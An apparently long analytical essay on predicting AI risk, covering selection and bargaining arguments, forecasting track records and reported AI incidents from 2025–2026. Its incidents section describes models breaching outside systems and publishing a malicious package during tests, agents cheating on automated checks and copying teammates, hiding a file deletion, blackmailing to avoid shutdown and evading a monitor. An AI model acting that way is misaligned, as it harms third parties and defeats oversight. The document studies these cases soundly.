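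Commercial competition doesn't have to make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the failures that the Lockerbie bombing exposed in 1988 helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer as it developed. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many uses and even its designers do not understand its inner workings. But they point out that breeders did not understand genes either. Breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident, but they still directed the selection.

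The weakest part of this reply is its assumption that the breeder can see the traits being selected. A dog that bites reveals its temperament, but an AI that understands how people choose between systems could hide the traits they reject. Boudry and Friederich answer that only an AI that was already selfish would do this, so selection can't be what made it selfish. That is a fair point about where selfishness comes from, but training could still produce the trait by accident, and selection could then preserve the systems that hide it best.

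Developers can also select for the wrong thing when they deliberately choose between models. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions. Only one had practised on tasks that it could not legitimately complete, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. The other scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but staff found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now regards leaving out those tasks as a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. Nobody wanted a reckless model, but the people choosing could judge usability from their daily work, while the difference in alignment was small enough to look like chance. Once the company understood the problem, it expanded training on such tasks, a correction that a blind process could not have made.

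Boudry and Friederich make an exception for AIs that "go feral". If systems copied themselves without human supervision, with some variation between copies, and competed for money and computing power, the copies that best resisted removal would multiply. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be a grave danger. Such AIs might also plan their own development, which would make the selection deliberate again but no longer planned by people.

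In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, a 2026 article for Quillette, Boudry discusses a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry that similarly distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises by itself. They warn that AI able to evolve could be dangerous long before it reached human intelligence. Viruses make this plausible, since people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. Boudry thinks such a scenario is further off than they suggest.

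Bad behaviour can spread among AI systems even if no system copies itself. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, whose work had to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Of those that saw a cheat the check had accepted, 94% cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's attempt, 34% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On Godfrey-Smith's dimensions this is far from textbook evolution, because the behaviour passes between contemporaries instead of from parent to offspring. The agents were still domesticated, in that people could retire the models, but nobody had chosen the trait that spread.

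### Trade, law and the cost of conflict

An AI whose goals conflict with ours might still leave people alone, because fighting uses up resources and trade is beneficial. Even an AI that is better than people at everything can gain by trading with them. Suppose it can make 100 designs or do 50 repairs in an hour, so it gives up two designs for each repair. A person who can make one design or do two repairs in an hour gives up half a design for each repair. If the AI gives the person one design in exchange for one repair, both come out ahead.

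This calculation compares trading with not trading and leaves out the option of taking what the other side has. It also doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after the invention of the tractor, but they cost more to feed than their work was worth. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

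A bargaining example shows when the cost of conflict protects the weaker side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people and an AI both want the output of some power stations, worth 100 units a year for ten years. If they fight, each side loses 50 units and the winner takes all 1,000. The AI has a 70% chance of winning. On average, it would get 700 − 50 = 650 units from a fight, and people would get 300 − 50 = 250. Both would therefore prefer any deal that gives the AI between 650 and 750 units and people the rest, such as a 70/30 split every year.

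Now suppose that both sides expect the AI's chance of winning to rise to 95% after one year, when 900 units remain. Keeping the deal would then give the AI 630 units, but fighting would give it 855 − 50 = 805 on average, so it would break its promise unless something stopped it. It would accept no less than 805, which leaves at most 95 for people. Even if the AI gave people all 100 units from the first year, they would end up with at most 195.

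| What happens | AI gets | People get |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides keep the 70/30 deal for ten years | 700 | 300 |
| They fight at once | 650 | 250 |
| They settle now, and the AI renegotiates after a year | At least 805 | At most 195 |

People do better by fighting at once, although both sides would prefer the 70/30 deal if the AI could bind itself to keep it. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used similar reasoning to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. In the AI example, people are the weaker party and start the war. If they could not fight, or did not notice the shift in power, they would simply lose most of what they had.

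Bargaining can also fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If people believed they had a 50% chance of winning, they would demand at least 450 units. The AI, still expecting to win 70% of the time, would demand at least 650. Together they would demand at least 1,100 units, but there are only 1,000 to divide.

Mutual dependence can make the deal hold. Suppose that only people can run the power stations, so the AI would lose 400 units in a fight instead of 50. After a year it could expect only 855 − 400 = 455 units from fighting, compared with 630 from keeping the deal. In this example the deal holds as long as the AI would lose more than 225 units in a fight. AI systems now depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. But an AI that could build robots to do this work would depend on people less, and the companies that own it might pay for the robots themselves.

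Greater capability might let an AI avoid people altogether, rather than fight them, by finding another source of energy. People likewise usually swim round jellyfish instead of exterminating them. This works only as long as using the other source is easier than taking what people have.

A court that could punish the AI would solve the problem of broken promises. Robin Hanson has argued that sharing laws with future machines matters more than sharing values with them. If many AI systems relied on property rights to deal with one another, each would have a reason to object when another seized people's property, because its own could be seized next. This argument depends on whether people would count as members of the system. The United States had courts and contracts in the nineteenth century but still broke many of its treaties with Native American nations.

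### How AI systems behaved in 2025 and 2026

Several of these premises can be checked by observation. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computers. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to find secret information on a target machine. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did because of an error in the set-up.

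In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

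This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. The model sought money, accounts and access because they would help with its task. But Anthropic found no sign that it had any goal beyond the task, and the model did not try to hide what it had done. It kept insisting that the internet it had reached was a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model admitted more often that it might do harm but carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic describes the faults as recklessness and biased reasoning. The case supports the claim that a capable agent will gather resources for almost any goal, but not the claim that training had given this model goals of its own.

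None of Anthropic's four incidents involved coordination between agents, but a separate incident at OpenAI did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days, using an unauthorised message board. This counts against relying on AI systems to restrain one another without first checking that they will.

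Anthropic later re-created the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The simulation software was set up to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test. The newer models did harm only after writing, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

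The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. Some of the most capable models cheat least, which suggests that greater capability does not make cheating unavoidable.

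Newer models are not always better behaved. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and reported that it carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two of its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

Researchers have also tested whether good behaviour carries over to situations that training did not cover. In experiments Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to prevent this. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the test brought its rate of blackmail close to zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Training a model to give people good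 advice about ethical dilemmas improved the test score just as much with about 1/28 of the training text, and that model also did better in a broader assessment.

Bad behaviour can carry over in the same way. Anthropic trained one model in conditions that encouraged cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that developers can't assume good conduct in training reflects a general disposition, but these experiments also show that the choice of training can make such a disposition more likely.

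### From present systems to much stronger ones

Evidence from present systems is least informative about whether an AI would try to take control. By the inequality above, an AI gains from trying only if its chance of success is greater than the share of its goal that it can achieve by cooperating. For present systems that chance is close to zero, so models with harmless goals and models with dangerous, open-ended ones would both cooperate, and their cooperation would not help anyone tell them apart. Misconduct is more informative, because it shows what a model will do when an opportunity looks good enough.

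Tests give models small opportunities of this kind, but the results become harder to interpret as models improve, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. A model's stated reasons can also mislead the people and programs that check it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

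Misconduct can also become more dangerous even if its rate stays constant. The Decoder reports that AISI warns more capable models could cheat in ways that do more harm and are harder to detect. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day and cheat on 0.8% of them, or 8,000 a day. If the worst result is a deleted file, the harm is tolerable. If one cheat in a million caused a catastrophe, there would be a catastrophe about every four months.

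Experiments that change a model's training and measure the effect are probably a better guide to how stronger systems will behave than counts of misconduct, at least while developers keep using similar methods. They show what causes the behaviour, and developers can repeat them on each new model. But they cover only the situations someone thinks of. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting evidence about whether the targets were real. With a much stronger model, developers would also have to anticipate situations in which it could take control, and they could not safely test these by giving the model a real chance to do so.

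## How well each way of predicting has done

Nobody can yet check a prediction about what a far more capable agent would do to people. But forecasters have used base rates and mechanistic arguments in construction, politics, medicine and physics, and later learned the outcomes. They can also compare several years of AI forecasts with what happened.

### Where base rates do better

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar ones ran late. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average, or 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it could, but they took 55.5 days. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted, and fewer than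 half by their worst-case date.

In another of these experiments, students who only recalled past assignments were still too optimistic. The bias disappeared when the researchers also had them work out how that experience applied to the current assignment. People did not make this mistake when predicting how long others would take.

Professional planners make similar errors. In 2002 the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten had cost more than planned. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg later collected data on more than 16,000 projects of many kinds, and only 8.5% of them met both their budget and their schedule.

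A forecast based on past projects can still be far too low. In 2004 consultants used the record of earlier railways to check the budget for one of Edinburgh's planned tram lines. The planners expected to spend £320 million, but the consultants advised allowing £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. The line that opened in 2014, on a partly different route, cost £776 million.

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers studied political forecasts, and their Good Judgment Project won a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. One type of question was whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. The project gave randomly chosen forecasters less than an hour of training, which included advice to start from a reference class. In Tetlock's example, someone who wants to know whether a particular family has a pet should first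 look up how many households have one, and only then consider the details of the family.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who gives it 50% scores 0.25. Over four years, the trained forecasters scored 6% to 11% better than untrained ones.

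The training covered several techniques, so this figure does not measure the benefit of comparison classes alone. But when forecasters labelled the reasoning behind their forecasts, the forecasts that cited comparison classes tended to be the most accurate.

All these forecasters had many past cases, which arose in much the same way as the new one. They also found out within a few years whether they were right.

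### The mixed record of mechanistic arguments

People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce extra beats. In the 1980s many doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo, in patients for whom the drugs had already reduced the extra beats. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo (3.5%).

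The drugs suppressed the extra beats, as the doctors expected. But the drugs also slow the electrical signals in the heart, which can set off a fatal rhythm in damaged muscle. The doctors had treated fewer extra beats as a sign of lower risk, but the drugs increased the risk. AI developers could make the same mistake if they train a model to do well on safety tests and assume it has become safer.

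CAST is famous because it went so badly, so it does not show how often such reasoning fails. Drug development gives a better idea, because companies rarely test a drug on people without a mechanistic reason to expect it to work. The trade association BIO estimated that about 8% of the drugs that entered human trials between 2011 and 2020 would win approval in the United States. Companies abandon some drugs for commercial reasons, but many others turn out to be ineffective or unsafe.

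Physicists working on the first nuclear weapons made one calculation that proved right and another that proved wrong. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could heat the air until nitrogen nuclei fused. The fusion would release energy and heat more air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. To check this, they compared the energy the reaction would produce with the energy it would lose as radiation. If the losses were larger at every temperature, the reaction would die out.

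In a 1946 report, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Even when they assumed that nitrogen reacts far more readily than they thought likely, they found that the heated air would lose energy faster than fusion produced it. The ratio of losses to gains fell as low as 1.6, but only at temperatures that no bomb then planned could produce in a large enough volume of air. No nuclear test has ignited the atmosphere, which is consistent with their calculation.

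In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it released 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, the more common of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, which fuelled more fusion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

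The philosopher Toby Ord compares these two calculations in *The Precipice* (2020) and concludes that their record is not good enough to risk humanity's future on. The two cases suggest why one calculation was safer to rely on, though they are too few to give a failure rate. The physicists studying the atmosphere only needed to know which of two quantities was larger, so they could deliberately overestimate the dangerous one. Even a large error in nitrogen's reaction rate would not have changed the answer. The designers of Castle Bravo needed an accurate figure for a fuel their country had never tested in a bomb, and they left out a reaction that mattered.

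Generous assumptions protect against errors in the quantities people include, but not against a process they overlook. An experiment can reveal such a process, as CAST did, but it is an option only if people can withstand a bad result.

Physical limits on computation resemble the atmospheric calculation because they hold for any AI design, but they are too high to protect people. Arguments about whether an AI would seize control are more like the Castle Bravo forecast, because they depend on several quantities that nobody has measured, and nobody can safely run the decisive experiment.

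### What experts and superforecasters expected in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared forecasts from experts on AI and other dangers with those from superforecasters, Tetlock's name for people with an excellent record on short-term questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over four months in 2022. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

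The table shows their estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of each group gave estimates below the lower figure, and a quarter gave estimates above the upper one.

| Group | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The expert median was about eight times the superforecaster median, and the experts disagreed widely among themselves. Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this was because there was little evidence that could have changed them. The participants' written reasons contained hardly any quantitative models of how powerful AI might lead to disaster. Some imagined an AI persuading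 the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Others thought an AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

### Why the two sides did not converge

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a 2023 project in which the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The worried participants were all experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

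At the start, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The discussions caused little of even this small change. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

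Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

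Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. In effect, the two groups had chosen different reference classes, and nothing they could learn in eight weeks would show which was right.

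The worried group also put more trust than the sceptics did in theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics had some reason for caution, because if an argument has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 33%. But the conclusion can be true even if one argument for it fails, because the same outcome may come about in other ways.

Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would come soon and change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the sceptics and the worried group. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the worried group cared more about progress in aligning AI, so evidence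 that would persuade one group might not persuade the other.

The groups were closer on broader and more distant outcomes. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The study defined "existential catastrophe" as extinction or a permanent collapse of the population or the economy. This definition excludes a future in which people live comfortably but have no control, so even the 20% is not an estimate of disempowerment.

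### Who predicted AI progress best

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the first 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

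Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend. The simple methods had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

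The participants with the best short-term forecasts were about as worried about extinction as the others. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, so the results do not help in choosing between the estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

Forecasts made after 2022 were often too cautious as well. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

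Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent progress most, experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. When those leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually happened in six to eighteen. Their forecasts were still closer than those of most outsiders, even though research on the planning fallacy gives a reason to distrust people's forecasts of their own projects.

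Todd also explains a mistake in his own forecasts. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was not clear whether the faster pace would last. He often predicted a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, which is usually sensible after an unusual year. Progress continued at the faster pace, so those forecasts were too low. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but a system scored 94% in September of that year.

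Extending a trend worked well only for forecasters who chose the right part of it. The longer record contained more data, but much of it came from a period of slower progress. Choosing which part to extend is a version of the reference-class problem, and forecasters could settle it only by waiting or by working out why progress had sped up.

Superforecasters have since come to expect faster AI progress than experts do on at least one question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expects that by 2028 AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert expects this by 2030.

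### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes a detailed model of AI progress and revises its forecasts regularly. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only small changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said they felt somewhat more confident.

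Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply changed their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because it was using AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

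All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

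METR's estimate was the biggest reason for the change. It covers only one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. But Lifland and colleagues used more than one method for the new forecast. They extended several recent trends, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and reran their model using only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate.

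Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. Five members of Sentinel, a forecasting group, had given median dates of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050 for the arrival of AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The group later moved the middle date from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026).

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. He was impressed by how quickly AI had gone from struggling with school math competitions to solving famous open problems. He thinks AI will advance similarly in AI research, because companies can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient,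 just as a mathematician can check a proof.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), doubt that AI's success at tasks with checkable answers carries over easily to open-ended ones, and see a growing gap between its performance on the two. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and his colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast society changes.

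Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also expects slower change. In a discussion with Kokotajlo (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that AI systems could keep speeding up research by a large factor with only a fixed supply of computing power and data.

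The two sides could settle part of this disagreement fairly soon. Patel's comparison with mathematics will look stronger if AI agents begin to produce open-ended research that expert reviewers accept, and Erdil's view will look stronger if progress stalls when companies cannot add computing power.

### Why a good record says little about rare events

A forecaster with an excellent record might still greatly overestimate the risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual ways of scoring forecasts could not reveal this error. They also doubt that any reference class is informative about this risk.

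They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance gets a forecast 10,000 times too high. F is the better forecaster, but the difference hardly affects their scores:

- G makes an error only on events with a true probability below 1%, which are about 1% of the total.
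- On each of those events, the error worsens G's expected Brier score by at most 0.01², or 0.0001.
- Averaged over all events, G's expected score is therefore worse by less than one in a million.
- Luck changes the score on a single event by about 0.3, so it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be confident that F was better.

The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, penalizes confident mistakes more severely. With that score, the number falls to about a hundred million forecasts, still far more than anyone can make.

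These numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, so one can easily score better by luck. If both answered the same questions, as people do in most tournaments, their scores would differ only on the rare events. About 100,000 questions would then be enough with either score, or about 1,000 if all of them concerned rare events.

Large overestimates are even easier to detect. Suppose that G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. If G were right, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would happen. Almost certainly none will, which would be strong evidence that G's forecasts are too high.

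Researchers can therefore detect overestimates of rare events if there are hundreds of similar questions. But whether AI will cause human extinction is a single question, and if the answer were yes, nobody would be alive to score the forecasts. A record on other rare events, such as bank failures or coups, would help only if skill at predicting them carried over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about AI, but mostly because of the reference-class problem rather than the mathematics of scoring.

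They also think that scoring encourages high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, giving zero probability to an event that then happens brings an infinite penalty, while overestimating a rare event adds very little penalty. A forecaster who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million gets the best expected score by giving the average, about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the lower figure. But that average is also the correct probability for someone that uncertain, so it is not evidence of exaggeration.

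### Predicting capability and predicting the outcome

Some forecasters have predicted well what AI systems would be able to do, but nobody has shown similar skill at predicting what will happen to people when those systems become far more capable than humans, because that has not happened yet.

Skill at predicting AI's progress does not guarantee skill at predicting its economic effects. Todd underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but he was right, as most forecasters were, that it would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. A forecaster who had predicted AI's progress perfectly but assumed the economy would change just as fast would have been wrong about the economy.

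Kokotajlo and Erdil also separated the two questions. They disagreed about when superintelligence would arrive and about how well AIs would treat humans they greatly outnumbered and outthought. They debated how much weight to give to the fact that current systems mostly seem nice, a question that a better forecast of the arrival date would not answer.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in November 2026 that there was a 50% chance of disaster if companies pressed ahead as fast as they could, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He also recommends a pause in research on more capable AI. If companies follow that advice, his forecast can't be tested, because it only covers what happens if they press ahead.

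Forecasts of capability still matter when predicting the outcome, because some people's low estimates of catastrophe depend on slow progress. The sceptics in the 2023 study gave a median date of 2450 for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future. If that happened in the 2030s instead, they would have to reconsider their 0.12% estimate for catastrophe by 2100. They might keep it low if they expected AI to treat people well or thought killing everyone would remain difficult.

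People can also check predictions about steps towards losing control. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago many of his colleagues expected plenty of warning before an AI takeover. They said people would first see AI agents escaping from containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems. Aaronson argues that all this has now happened and that sceptics should not simply demand new signs.

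He is right that people who named those signs in advance should now take the risk more seriously. But he is reporting the signs from memory, and nobody kept a full list that included the ones that never appeared. His colleagues also imagined agents pursuing strange goals of their own, whereas the models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents broke into outside systems to complete their assigned tasks.

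## When past cases can set a bound, and how to combine them with mechanisms

Base rates worked well for railway budgets, student theses and political questions, where the new cases closely resembled the old ones. But the mathematics of probability doesn't guarantee that a past rate applies to a new case. As the philosopher John Pollock notes in *Probable Probabilities* (2007), knowing the rates for two classes doesn't determine the rate for cases that belong to both. A forecaster who uses a past rate as a limit on the risk from AI therefore has to assume that the rate applies to AI.

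If we assume exchangeability, the rate of bad outcomes for the weaker party in past cases carries over to the new case. Another assumption, monotonicity, is that outcomes never get better for the weaker party as the capability gap grows. If that is true, the past rate is a minimum for any wider gap.

### When the old rate carries over

Cases are exchangeable if shuffling them wouldn't change the probabilities a forecaster gives, because nothing known about any one of them affects the outcome. Suppose a planner has records of 20 finished hospitals and is about to build another. If all 21 are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the largest overrun. Even without knowing why hospitals run late, the planner can give the new one a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of overrunning by more than all the others. In general, after n exchangeable cases, the chance that the next one sets a record is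 1/(n + 1).

A known difference between the past cases and the new one can make this calculation worthless. Before Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986, space shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew member. The night before the launch, the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues warned that cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The forecast was below freezing, and the seals had never been colder than about 12°C at any earlier launch. Managers went ahead, a seal failed, and all seven crew members died.

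*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares that warning with warnings about AI. The paper treats the two cases as differing in degree, because the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. The difference is still considerable, because the engineers could inspect and test the seals, and nobody can do anything similar with an AI far more capable than people. Boisjoly had found soot behind a seal after the coldest earlier launch, and his company could chill a seal in a laboratory and measure how slowly it sprang back.

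Past harm from AI is not exchangeable with future harm either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal writes that a count of deaths so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current AI, not the future systems people worry about.

A limit based on past cases can still hold when a new case differs from them in some ways, if the forecaster knows whether the differences raise or lower the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that people today face the same yearly risk of natural extinction as their ancestors did. A larger population and better technology have probably lowered many natural risks, which makes an upper limit safer. The limit fails for risks that have grown, such as a new disease that aeroplanes can spread. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also extended the record from 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*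 to two million years of the genus *Homo*. This tightened the likely limit from 1 in 87,000 a year to 1 in 870,000, but they had to assume that much earlier kinds of human faced the same risk.

### When past cases give a minimum

A forecaster can accept that AI differs from every past case and argue that the difference makes things worse. If a modest lead was enough for people to wipe out most of the largest land animals, a greater lead should do at least as much damage. Let r(g) be the probability that the weaker party suffers some outcome when the gap in capability is g. If r never falls as g rises, and AI's lead over people exceeds the lead in the past cases, the past rate is a lower bound on the probability for AI.

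Insects seem to refute the claim that a wider gap in capability makes the weaker side less likely to survive. The gap between people and insects is far wider than that between people and Neanderthals, yet most insect species survived the spread of humans and the Neanderthals did not. Most insects compete little with people, breed fast and are hard to remove. The Rocky Mountain locust was an exception. It devoured crops across the American West in the 1870s and was extinct by the early twentieth century, probably because farmers had ploughed up the river valleys where it laid its eggs.

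The comparison with insects widens the gap by making the weaker party less capable. With AI, people stay roughly as they are while the stronger party improves, so a better test is to follow one weaker party as the stronger one gains ability. Passenger pigeons lived alongside people for thousands of years. Then commercial hunters began using the telegraph to locate nesting flocks and railways to ship the birds to cities, and the last passenger pigeon died in a zoo in 1914. Blue whales were too fast for sailing ships, but steam power and explosive harpoons brought them close to extinction. Most countries stopped commercial whaling in the 1980s, and several whale populations have grown since, even though ships and sonar kept improving. Greater human ability made things worse for whales until most people stopped wanting their oil and meat.

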